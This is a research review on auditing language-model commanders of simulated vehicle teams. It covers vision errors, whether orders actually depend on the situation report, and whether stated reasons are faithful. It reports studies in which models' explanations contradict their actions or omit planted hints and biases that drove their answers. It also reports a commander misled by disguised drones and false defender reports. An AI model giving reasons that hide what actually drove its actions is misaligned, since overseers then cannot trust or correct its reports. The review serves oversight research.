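Wang and colleagues built their report-writer on a small model from early 2025, and the best models are now much stronger. The closest evidence about that small model comes from Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoScope*, who tested eight freely available vision-language models on counting cars, trucks, ships and storage tanks in aerial photographs. One of them was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the commander's vision model before its extra training. Its average undercount passed 20% once a picture held six to ten objects, and a five-against-five game starts with ten vehicles. Deng and colleagues fitted each model's typical answer, $c$, to the true number, $n$:

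$$c(n) = a\,n^{\gamma}$$

For this model $a$ is 1.10 and $\gamma$ is 0.70, so for ten objects the formula gives an answer of about 5.5. In patches that contained none of the objects, the model's average count was about two. Such false counts are worrying in a report that has to describe how the teams are distributed across every region of the map.

These numbers don't apply directly to the arena. Objects in the aerial photographs were often only a few pixels wide, and Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned their model for the task. When Deng and colleagues gave a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, drone photographs with larger objects, its average error stayed within 15% for up to 40 objects. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), which reviews a decade of work on aerial images and video, also concludes that accuracy depends heavily on altitude, viewpoint and object size, and that larger models improve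 it little.

Vision-language models also have difficulty with spatial relations between objects. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the correct direction from one object to another only about two-thirds of the time, even when rectangles already marked both objects. Deng and colleagues used ordinary software to calculate directions from the objects' positions, and their full method raised the same model's score on a test of spatial relations by 10.5 percentage points. Designers of a language-model commander could also use software to calculate distances and lines of sight. An auditor could then redo the calculations, although a wrong coordinate would still produce a wrong relation.

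The best recent evidence on the strongest models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and in 92.4% of the groups it got all four variants right on all four tries. Some models that scored nearly as well on single tries were much less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 behind on the stricter measure. A commander needs this consistency because each report contains many facts and a game needs many reports.

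Most of the mistakes were of kinds that would damage a situation report. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, including 31% that misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% that miscounted objects. Hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failed cases. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

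None of this gives an error rate for a commander, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves out questions that models found too easy. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.8% on a single try in Kelly and colleagues' test, was the best model on this one, but it solved only 65.6% of the questions within three tries and 27.5% of the counting questions. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the top model score of 10.6%, against 96.1% for people. Scores this far apart depend mainly on which questions the researchers picked. The commander's error rate therefore has to come from its own images, and the tests are more useful for showing which entries to distrust, namely counts, positions and anything partly hidden.

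### What an auditor would need

In a simulator, the designers can log the true state of the arena alongside every situation report. They should also publish the rule for matching reported vehicles to real ones, the position errors in metres, and the share of reports with no errors, which would replace the 6% calculation with a measurement. *PEM* recommends separate statistics for different levels of occlusion, which would show whether the report a commander receives fails during fights.

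Outside a simulator, the true state usually isn't available to log, so the auditor needs the original image and the time it was taken. Nobody can identify an omitted vehicle from the report alone, but the image lets a person at least check the vehicles that were visible.

A second vision-language model can check the image, but its errors may coincide with the first one's, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same variant of a question. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models did so. A conventional object detector, which is a different kind of program, may be a better check. *GroundCount* (2026) reports that adding a detector's output to the prompt raised the best model's counting accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, to 81.3%.

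The report should also include uncertainty, as in "vehicle 3 at (12, 7), within 2 metres, partly hidden". The report that Wang and colleagues describe has no place for it, and models don't reliably express uncertainty unprompted. Kelly and colleagues found some hedging in 39% of failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't measure hedging in correct answers, so it isn't known whether hedging indicates error. Stated uncertainty should also be tested against the true state. About nine in ten of the positions marked as 90% certain should be right.

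The planner might perform worse if it receives the detector's confidence scores. In *GroundCount*, four of the five models counted more accurately without these scores in the prompt. The designers could still log the scores for the auditor, provided the log also shows that the planner never received them.

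## Whether the orders depend on the report

An accurate situation report can explain an order only if the commander used it. The best argument that it did is based on the system's design, since a commander that never receives the image can learn about the scene only from text that can be logged. The commander might still send vehicle 3 to the north exit because of a tendency learned in training, but not because of something in the image that the report omitted.

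### A formula for mediation

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define this property for self-driving cars. Their model writes three pieces of text before it plans a path: a description of the scene, a justification, and a choice of manoeuvre such as "turn right". Such models ordinarily work as follows:

$$\pi_\theta(a,z\mid o) = \pi_\theta(a\mid z,o)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(z_k\mid z_{<k},o)$$

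Here $o$ is the observation, which includes the camera image, and $a$ is the action, the planned path. The written stages are $z_1$ to $z_K$, together called $z$, and $z_{<k}$ are those before stage $k$. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with trained weights $\theta$, assigns to what is left of the bar given what is right of it. Since $o$ is to the right of every bar, the model still has the image when it chooses the path, so the image can affect the path directly.

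In a strict chain, $o$ affects only the first stage:

$$\pi_\theta(a,z\mid o) = p(z_1\mid o)\prod_{k=2}^{K}p(z_k\mid z_{k-1})\;p(a\mid z_K)$$

Each stage depends only on the one before it, and the action depends only on the last stage. For the ground-vehicle commander of Wang and colleagues, the report $S$ can serve as the single written stage. With $I$ for the image and $U$ for the orders, the chain is $p(S\mid I)\,p(U\mid S)$, and the architecture guarantees it. (It guarantees nothing similar for the planner's stated reasons, because the planner still has the report when it writes the orders.)

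Foutter and colleagues also give a condition for what should happen when someone edits a stage:

$$p\big(a \mid z_1,\dots,z_{k-1},\,o,\,do(z_k=z')\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K} p(a\mid z_K)\;p(z_{k+1},\dots,z_K\mid z')$$

The expression $do(z_k=z')$ means overwriting stage $k$ with a new text $z'$. The left side is the probability of the action after this edit, with the original image and earlier stages unchanged. On the right side, the model writes the remaining stages from the edited text alone, and the sum averages the probability of the action over everything it might write. If the two sides are equal, the image affects the action only through the text at stage $k$. Changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" must then produce a right turn, even if the image suggests staying in the lane. For the commander, the condition reduces to $p(U\mid do(S=S'),I)=p(U\mid S')$, so an edited report should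 lead to the same orders whatever the original image shows.

### When another path stays open

Direct paths can matter a great deal in practice. For *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several driving models, most of them from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also the base of Wang and colleagues' report-writer. The main version received camera images and a text with the car's speed, recent route and destination, then wrote its reasons and a planned route. It scored 92.38 in simulated driving, and 92.17 when the researchers replaced the decision in its reasons with an incompatible one from another scene. A version trained without the text about the car scored 79.19, while one trained with that text but without images or reasons scored 92.54.

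So the planned path came mostly from the car's own recent motion. Song and colleagues also tested a version of the model with further reinforcement learning, mirroring the sideways part of that recorded motion. In every sample they inspected, the car then planned its manoeuvre in the opposite direction, but the reasons it gave still supported the original one.

Removing the image therefore doesn't ensure that a commander's orders depend on the report if other information can bypass it. *Harnessing Language for Coordination* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2024) gave its planner a software-generated text description of the map, because the models of the time placed units badly from a picture. The planner also received instructions from a human player. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game with text observations and structured orders, a model can also have a scratchpad that lasts between turns,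 a handbook of skills and a chat with its ally. All of these can affect the orders, so an auditor needs them in the log.

Some evidence suggests that a model relies more on its written text when it can't see the original input. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) compares language models that must answer from their written reasoning alone with similar models that can still read the question. Corrupting the reasoning lowered the probability of the answer more in the restricted models. The restriction lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

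### Why consistency isn't enough

Foutter and colleagues kept the image available to their model, so the chain they describe is a goal that the architecture doesn't enforce. They first tested whether better driving comes with better explanations, using versions of the driving model Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. One annotator compared the two versions' explanations of 200 driving scenes, judging whether they differed and whether each fitted the image. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the later version's explanation was better, but it also improved where the earlier version's was better and where neither fitted. They call the link inconclusive, which seems right given one annotator and 200 scenes split into six groups.

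They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge whether parts of a record agree. It checks five pairs:

- the image and the scene description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the training data. On a sample that four people also labelled, its labels matched the majority's 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Foutter and colleagues used the critic's verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning, alongside a reward for staying close to a human driver's path.

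| Reported gain | Result with the critic | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 61.4% of records fully consistent | 57.5%, with a reward for reasons that match an expert's |
| 18% | 61.4% of records fully consistent | 43.4%, with a reward for path accuracy and none for the reasons |
| 1.6 times | 7.6% appropriate responses to added hazards | 4.6%, for Alpamayo-1.5 |

The 4% and 18% are percentage points, measured on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The model's path error was about 4% higher than with the path reward alone. The hazard test used only 66 scenes, so 1.6 times means roughly five successes compared with three. Gemini labelled the critic's training data and then judged all these results, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with Gemini.

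The proof about consistency is short. Let $R(u,v)$ be 1 if two parts of the record agree and 0 if they don't, and multiply the five results:

$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

The product is 1 only if every pair agrees. The proof assumes that a model satisfies the chain, so that each stage comes from the one before it, and that a perfect judge supplies $R$. It concludes that every pair agrees and $\mathcal{F}=1$. Consistency is therefore necessary for the chain to hold, and an inconsistent record shows that it failed at some stage. Consistency isn't sufficient, because a model can choose its path directly from the image and write five agreeing parts to accompany it, in which case overwriting the text wouldn't change the path.

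The proof of necessity treats "comes from" as if it meant "agrees with". A car could turn left whenever it has written "turn right", and use nothing else to decide. It would satisfy the chain and the condition on edits, yet any reader would call its record inconsistent. Foutter and colleagues avoid this problem by defining consistency as the ability to trace information in one stage to an earlier one, but Gemini and the annotators judged consistency in the ordinary sense.

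The hazard test doesn't settle the matter either, because Foutter and colleagues edited the image and left the text alone. Adding a burning car to the image could change both the reasons and the path without the reasons affecting the path. The test would need to rule that out to be the direct test of causality they describe.

### What the wiring leaves open

A planner that ignores its report satisfies every condition for mediation. If it always sends vehicle 3 to the centre, editing the report doesn't change the order, as the formula correctly predicts. Mediation therefore rules out hidden routes without showing that the planner uses the report. It also can't show how the planner weighed the two opponents near vehicle 2 against the word "contested". The planner's training and standing instructions can affect every order without appearing in any report.

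The wording may also carry information that a reader would miss. Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which are built much like the commander. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes these models as an encoder $g$, which turns an input $x$ into a list of named concepts, $\hat{c}=g(x)$, and a second part $f$, which predicts the label from those concepts alone, $\hat{y}=f(\hat{c})$. The names are supposed to show what the prediction is based on, but the concept values often carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage.

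*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives an example in which a model has to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts. Two yes-or-no answers can sort ten digits into at most four groups. But when the concepts are probabilities, even uninformative ones can give high accuracy. Suppose one concept is "this is a 3". The encoder might give it 0.08 for a picture of an 8 and 0.001 for a picture of a 1. A person would read both as "not a 3", while the second part of the model can learn to use the difference. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

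$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the value the model passes on and $Y$ is the label. Accurate concepts offer no protection, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, since they can be right and still carry something extra.

A situation report could leak information in the same way. Suppose the vision model tends to write "near the exit" for an opponent in plain view and "by the exit" for one that is half hidden. A planner trained on many such reports could learn to hold back when the report uses "by". Every entry would be true, and no reader would notice the signal.

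How likely this is depends on how the two parts are trained. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites a finding that training both parts together caused significant leakage, even when the researchers had explicitly decorrelated the concepts. Wang and colleagues describe training their two models separately, which removes most of the pressure towards a private code. Their planner could still have learned to rely on quirks in the vision model's reports if it was trained on them.

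Leakage also makes corrections hard to interpret. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that leaky models behave erratically when people edit their concepts. A correct edit can lower accuracy because it supplies only the concept's intended meaning, without the leaked information the model also uses. An auditor who corrects a vehicle's coordinates and gets a worse order therefore can't conclude that the planner is bad at using coordinates.

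*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to reduce each concept to yes or no before the prediction. The equivalent for a commander would be software that sorts the report into fields, rounds the coordinates and rewrites the report from a fixed template. The planner would lose some nuance, but it would never receive the vision model's wording.

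*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also has a neat test for leakage. The test retrains the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images, so that the labels no longer describe them. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should now be no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The paper's own method showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier method leaked strongly.

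Researchers have also built these bottlenecks into multi-agent controllers. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes hard versions, which choose actions from the concepts alone, from soft ones, which add unnamed numbers. The hard version needs concepts that contain everything the action depends on, which the paper calls a strict assumption in practice. The soft version avoids that requirement by letting information reach the action without passing through the concepts. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), each agent acts only on its own concept estimates. If two agents collide, an investigator can compare their estimates to find which one misjudged its teammate's position. The method would suit an auditor, provided the estimates don't leak information beyond the concepts they name.

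### An intervention test for a commander

To find out what the orders depend on, an auditor can edit one item in the report and run the planner again. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give general forms for the two results to look for:

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

$f$ is the planner, $x$ is the report and $g$ is the edit. The equation on the left applies to edits that should not change the orders. In the equation on the right, $g'$ is the change in the orders that the edit should cause.

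Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, ran tests of this kind on single simulated robots. Replacing "pick" with "grab", or adding an irrelevant object, should not change the robot's path, while moving the target should change it in proportion. They made 9,320 edited cases from 1,864 tasks that the robots had completed. Adding an irrelevant object caused failures most often. About 77% of the cases failed with a tolerance of 0.1 metres and 25% with 0.3 metres, so an auditor should fix the tolerance for waypoints before running the test.

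Wang and colleagues can get the expected changes in orders from the rule-based teacher that trained their commander. One of its rules calls for an attack when a visible opponent is within engagement range, and another calls for a retreat when a hidden opponent is within threat range. If the opponent is within both ranges and no higher-priority rule applies, changing it from visible to hidden in the report should turn an attack into a retreat. The teacher could also supply the expected orders after an edit to a vehicle's position or team. A commander's orders may differ from its teacher's for good reasons, but if changing visibility never affects them, the commander probably isn't using the report's entries about who can see whom.

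An auditor who edits a team's report has to carry each change through the unit, local and region levels, or the planner will receive a contradiction. It can also be hard to decide which orders should stay the same. If vehicle 2 no longer needs help, vehicle 3 becomes free, and a good commander might reassign half the team. The safest edits for this purpose change only details that no sensible plan depends on, such as the order in which the report lists the vehicles. *The Default Trap* (2026) uses this kind of edit on single agents that handle shop and airline accounts, reversing a list while keeping its contents fixed.

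The auditor should also rerun the unedited report, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The counts below are invented for illustration. Suppose vehicle 3 receives an order to attack in 20 reports.

| Change to the report | Expected order for vehicle 3 | Orders that changed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 2 |
| The opponent becomes hidden | Different | 15 |
| A wreck at the far end moves one metre | Same | 3 |
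| The same facts in other words | Same | 4 |
| The vehicles appear in reverse order | Same | 9 |

Visibility clearly matters here, since hiding the opponent changed 15 orders and chance alone changed 2. The wreck and the wording made little difference, although 20 reports are too few to be sure. Rearranging the list changed 9 orders. This is the kind of habit that sent vehicle 3 to the north exit in the first section's invented example, and reading the reports would never have revealed it. The auditor needs both edits that should change the orders and edits that shouldn't, because a planner that gave random orders would do well on the first kind, and one that always gave the same order would do perfectly on the second.

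Existing results on paraphrases suggest that structured interfaces make plans less sensitive to wording. *MobiAgent* (2026) tests two robot planners, both running on GPT-5.4, on three wordings of the same four tasks. The number of steps varied by 3.25 on average for the planner that wrote steps freely, and by 1.00 for the one that chose from a fixed catalogue. On one task the free-form planner produced 6, 12 and 3 steps, while the other produced 12 each time, though the steps themselves may have differed. *Edit-As-Act* (2026), a system for rearranging 3D rooms, reached the same final scene 94.6% of the time when researchers reworded its instructions. Both tests changed the wording of a person's instructions but not the description of the scene.

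Older models giving free-form answers were much less consistent. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five models' recommendations differed far more than rewording would explain.

### The nearest tests on teams

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on a language model that commands a team, but the method exists for single agents. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step in the record of a failed run and repeats everything after it, to find the step whose replacement turns failure into success. *Project Ariadne* (2026) does something similar with contradictory reasoning steps.

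*When the Plan Changes* (2026) studies simulated teams whose objective changes partway through, a setting closer to command. It separates agents that never received the update from those that received it but carried on as before. This matters for a commander too, because an unchanged order means something different if the edit never reached the planner.

The closest evidence comes from the simulated perimeter defense in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*. In one experiment, a GPT-6.1 Sol commander received a text description and a picture of each approaching object. The researchers replaced the pictures of hostile drones with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds and changed nothing else. The commander then left intruders without a defender in 61% of its decisions about them, up from 16%. A one-sentence warning in the prompt that some intruders might be disguised as birds reduced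 this to 25%.

These effects are large, although they come from only five starting positions. They also show why a direct path is a problem for auditors. The picture changed the orders even though the text listed each object's velocity and intruders often flew faster than any bird in the game. The answer format had no field for what the commander took each object to be.

In another experiment, one compromised defender reported an intruder 10 units from its true location in an arena 100 units wide. The commander accepted at least one such report in 55 of 60 games. But the researchers measured how often intruders got through, which can't show whether the orders followed the false position. With GPT-6.1 Sol in command, intruders got through in 4 of 60 games with false reports and in 8 of 60 without them.

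Neither experiment presented the commander with the same decision twice. The paired games began identically and diverged as soon as the model's answers differed, so the results compare whole games. The researchers have published every recorded answer, so anyone could replay a game up to a chosen decision, change one picture or one line of text, and query the model again.

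## Whether the stated reasons produce the orders

A planner can use every line of its situation report and still give a false account of how it chose its orders. Suppose it writes that vehicle 2 is outnumbered, that the nearest ally should help, and that vehicle 3 is the nearest ally. It might then conclude that vehicle 3 should stay where it is, which doesn't follow from those reasons. Or it might conclude that vehicle 3 should support vehicle 2, but then order vehicle 3 to retreat.

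Software can easily catch an order that contradicts the conclusion just above it. Models seem to make more mistakes in drawing the conclusion from the reasons, and those mistakes are harder to check for.

### From the conclusion to the action

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured the two steps separately in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the ground-vehicle paper.) Poker suits the purpose because a simple rule can give a reference answer for every decision. The rule compares two numbers. A hand's equity is the share of the pot it would win on average, which the simulator estimated from 500 random deals. The pot odds are the price of staying in the hand:

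$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{c}{P + c}$$

Here $c$ is the number of chips needed to call (match the current bet), and $P$ is the number already in the pot. The rule folds if the equity is below the pot odds, raises if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise calls.

In one version of the test, the models reasoned step by step, wrote their decision on a labelled line, and then gave the action in a form the simulator could execute. Wang compared the action with the conclusion in two ways. One program searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match, and the other read the labelled line.

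| Model | Mismatch, from phrases | Mismatch, from the label | Responses with a readable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | No usable figure | 1.4% | 62% |

Most of the apparent mismatch came from the phrase search. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and a simple program often picks the wrong one. Measuring a commander's consistency from free prose could lead to the same mistake, so the planner should write its conclusion for each vehicle in a labelled field.

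The low rates are less impressive than they look, because a model that has just written "call" on a labelled line only has to repeat the word. A commander can make more kinds of mistakes, because it writes orders for five or more vehicles, and an order can have the right action type but the wrong waypoint. If it concludes that vehicle 3 should support vehicle 2, a Support order that sends vehicle 3 away from vehicle 2 would still pass a check on the action type alone.

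### From the reasons to the conclusion

For the other step, Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 150 hands with a prompt that required labelled lines for its equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule, and its decision. Of 1,928 complete responses, 62.1% matched the reference action. Wang then sorted the errors that had all four lines and did the same for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
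|---|---|---|
| Estimated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Reasonable inputs, but the rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline hand | 28.8% | 40.1% |

One of Haiku's misapplications shows how this works. The model put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, which is what a player would face if calling cost 20 chips and the pot held 100. The threshold for raising was therefore

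$$0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217$$

Since 0.42 is well above 0.217, the rule requires a raise. The model had written out that rule correctly one line earlier, but it called. It then wrote that the call was profitable and the hand too marginal to raise against several opponents.

A mismatch like this is strong evidence that the explanation is incomplete. Applying the rule to the stated numbers would have led to a raise, so something else must have contributed to the decision. A match would be weaker evidence that the explanation is accurate, because a model can reach a decision some other way and then write numbers that support it. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied the rule, but about four-fifths of its larger errors in equity were underestimates. Those could be ordinary mistakes, or a bias toward caution could be affecting the estimates instead of the final step. The four lines aren't enough to tell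 which.

In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 misapplications, the rule required a raise and the model chose a more cautious action. Wang argues that poor arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. But raising is the most aggressive action available, so when the rule requires a raise, every possible error is on the cautious side. The 99.5% is surprising only if the rule often required a fold or a call, and Wang doesn't report how often it did. When nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any hand whose equity is above 5%, which many good players would also disagree with. The size of the errors is better evidence against poor arithmetic, since the model's own equity estimate exceeded the raising threshold by 0.19 on average.

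According to Wang, hedging language such as "marginal strength" overrides the rule. In the printed example, though, the hedging comes after the decision. A language model writes its text in order, so the hedging can't have caused the decision. It may reflect a judgement the model had already made, or it may justify a choice that had another cause.

Wang also tried a firmer prompt, instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically, leave out caveats, and raise even with a weak-looking hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and 96.4% of the remaining ones were still risk-averse. Wang takes the drop as support for the hedging explanation, but the instruction to raise might have caused it alone. A prompt that banned caveats without mentioning raises would have separated the two effects.

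The prompt also supplied the rule word for word and told the model to copy it, although Wang describes it as the agent's own restated rule. The study therefore tests whether a model follows a rationale that someone else supplied. A commander trained on an expert system's explanations is in a similar position.

Flash-Lite matched the reference in only 49.3% of decisions when Wang put a rule in its prompt, its lowest score under any of four prompts. This doesn't establish that including a rule is unhelpful, because the rule in the prompt differed from the one used for scoring. The prompt allowed the model to "call or raise" whenever the equity exceeded the pot odds, while the scoring required a raise above a margin of 0.05. In the hand described above, a call would have obeyed the prompt and still counted as an error.

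### Explanations that contradict the controls

Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) studied stated reasons in a physical setting, using language models to control the temperature in a box about half a metre wide. Once a minute, the model chose the heater's power and whether a fan was on or off. Each response gave a short explanation, then the settings. The five models ranged from the one-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024.

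They sorted the explanations by five qualities:

- whether the model understood what the heater and the fan do
- whether the explanation agreed with the settings
- whether it went deeper than "too cold, so heat"
- whether it tied the devices, the error and the goal together
- whether it considered past and future temperatures

They describe how often each model showed each quality in words such as "rarely" and "occasionally", without counts.

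The two smallest models sometimes gave commands that contradicted their stated reasons. With the box exactly at its target temperature, Phi-4 Mini wrote that no action was needed but turned on the fan. With the box too cold, Gemma-3 wrote that the heater setting needed to increase but set it to zero. The ground-vehicle commander's planner is between these two models in size, although unlike them, it was trained for its task.

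A stated reason can match the setting and still be wrong. When the box was 5°C too warm, Phi-4 Mini wrote that it should increase the heater to reduce the temperature, and it did set the heater to full power. This is more useful to an auditor than the fan example, because the text shows that the model, or at least its explanation, has the effect of the heater backwards.

Østensen and colleagues report that the explanations of the two largest models, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, always agreed with their settings, but their own examples include exceptions. In one, GPT-4o gave the previous heater setting as 0.40 and proposed to reduce it slightly, but its new setting was 0.50. In another, it proposed reducing the heater to zero, but its plan began with the heater at half power. The first error would be easy to miss because it appears in a long, fluent paragraph about energy use.

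The more serious limitation is that all five qualities concern plausibility. Østensen and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the process behind the settings, but still conclude that sufficiently capable models can act as interpretable controllers. Their evidence is that the models with better explanations also controlled the temperature better, a correlation they call strong without giving a figure. A more capable model would probably do both better even if its explanations had no effect on its settings. They could have tested for an effect by replacing an explanation with one that called for different settings and having the model write the settings again.

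### Plans found and then lost

Longer reasoning creates another problem, because the text may contain a good plan that the planner never issues. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such plans in the reasoning of three versions of a DeepSeek reasoning model, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 500 planning puzzles. The puzzles, such as stacking blocks and moving packages, are of the kind researchers use to test robot planners.

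The researchers checked the model's plans while it was still reasoning. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" or "alternatively" when they change direction. At these points the researchers paused the model and had a temporary copy write out the plan implied by the reasoning so far. A plan validator checked that plan. The researchers then discarded the copy and let the original continue unaffected. They checked the plan a final time when the reasoning ended.

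The fourth column below converts the third into a share of all 500 runs.

| Model | Runs with a valid final plan | Failed runs in which a valid plan had appeared | The same runs as a share of all runs | Successful runs with no valid plan seen earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.4% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 23.1% |
| 14 billion | 54.8% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 34.7% |
| 32 billion | 82.8% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 30.4% |

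The largest model failed only 86 times, and in 29 of those runs (33.7%) it had found a valid plan and then lost it. Of the 29, 27 were on Miconic, a type of puzzle about scheduling a lift. Losing a valid plan was therefore uncommon overall, but it accounted for most of this model's failures on Miconic.

These plans seem to have been real. When Xu and colleagues stopped each model at its first valid plan, the success rates rose to 13.0%, 60.0% and 88.6%. The gains equal the percentages in the fourth column.

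The last column may matter more to an auditor, because in about three in ten successful runs of the two larger models, the final plan was valid although none of the checked plans had been, even at the end of the reasoning. The answer in these runs seems to have contained something that the reasoning had not reached. Some of these cases are probably errors in the method, since the copy's plans agreed with human readings at 87.5% of 128 test points.

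The plan in a commander's logged reasoning could likewise differ from its orders. An investigator who finds a sensible plan in the reasoning might wrongly assume that the vehicles received it. Comparing the last plan in the reasoning with the orders would reveal the difference, if the log contains both in full.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

All these checks compare one part of the record with another, so they can't find a cause that doesn't appear in the planner's output. To detect such a cause, researchers have to introduce it deliberately.

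Most of this work goes back to two 2023 studies, by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's group arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the chosen answers and never mentioned the pattern. This closely resembles the invented commander's choice of vehicle 3 because it came last in the list. Lanham's group edited the reasoning itself by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. According to Young, they found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

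Newer models still leave things out. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Young's test of 12 models, mentioned in the first section, followed the same approach. Each model answered a question without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. If it switched to that answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. This happened in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, but the rate depended heavily on the hint:

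| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had supposedly given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question contains the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% |

The lowest rate is worrying for any commander that receives its own earlier orders. If the commander keeps ordering vehicle 3 to support vehicle 2 mainly because it gave that order last turn, its stated reasons may well cite the current situation instead.

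None of these percentages can be applied directly to a language-model commander. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier one, probably in part because the hints were more explicit and the judging was broader. A different way of judging the same responses raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness. Omission was still common across the studies, and larger models were not reliably better in Young's data.

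The choice of which text to log also matters. Reasoning models write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A designer who saves space by logging only a one-line justification for each order may discard the text that mentions the real influence.

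A correct decision is no guarantee either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how far each step of a model's reasoning depends on things that don't logically support it. Let $A_i$ be a step, with the final answer as the last one, and let $A_{<i}$ be everything written before it. Let $\sigma(A_i)$ be the earlier steps that are enough to justify $A_i$, given the question $q$. The unexplained dependence is

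$$D_1 = \sum_i I\big(A_i;\; A_{<i}\setminus\sigma(A_i)\;\big|\; q,\,\sigma(A_i)\big)$$

where $I$ again measures how much one quantity reveals about another, this time once the items after the bar are known. If the justifying steps account for all of a model's dependence on its earlier text, $D_1$ is zero. Dividing $D_1$ by the total dependence on earlier steps gives a score for unfaithfulness. On mathematical questions and questions that require several facts, higher scores went with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions, but their relation to whether the answer was right was weak or inconsistent. So a commander that gives good orders may still have given false reasons for them.

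Training can reduce some omissions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model when its reasoning helps a second model predict what it would do in a changed situation. The score for one piece of reasoning is

$$F = \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\,\big]$$

The second model, $g$, receives the original question $x_o$, the reasoning $r_o$, the answer $y_o$ and a changed question $x_c$. The score is 1 if $g$ predicts $y_c$, the first model's answer to the changed question, and 0 otherwise. This measures simulatability using a language model instead of a person.

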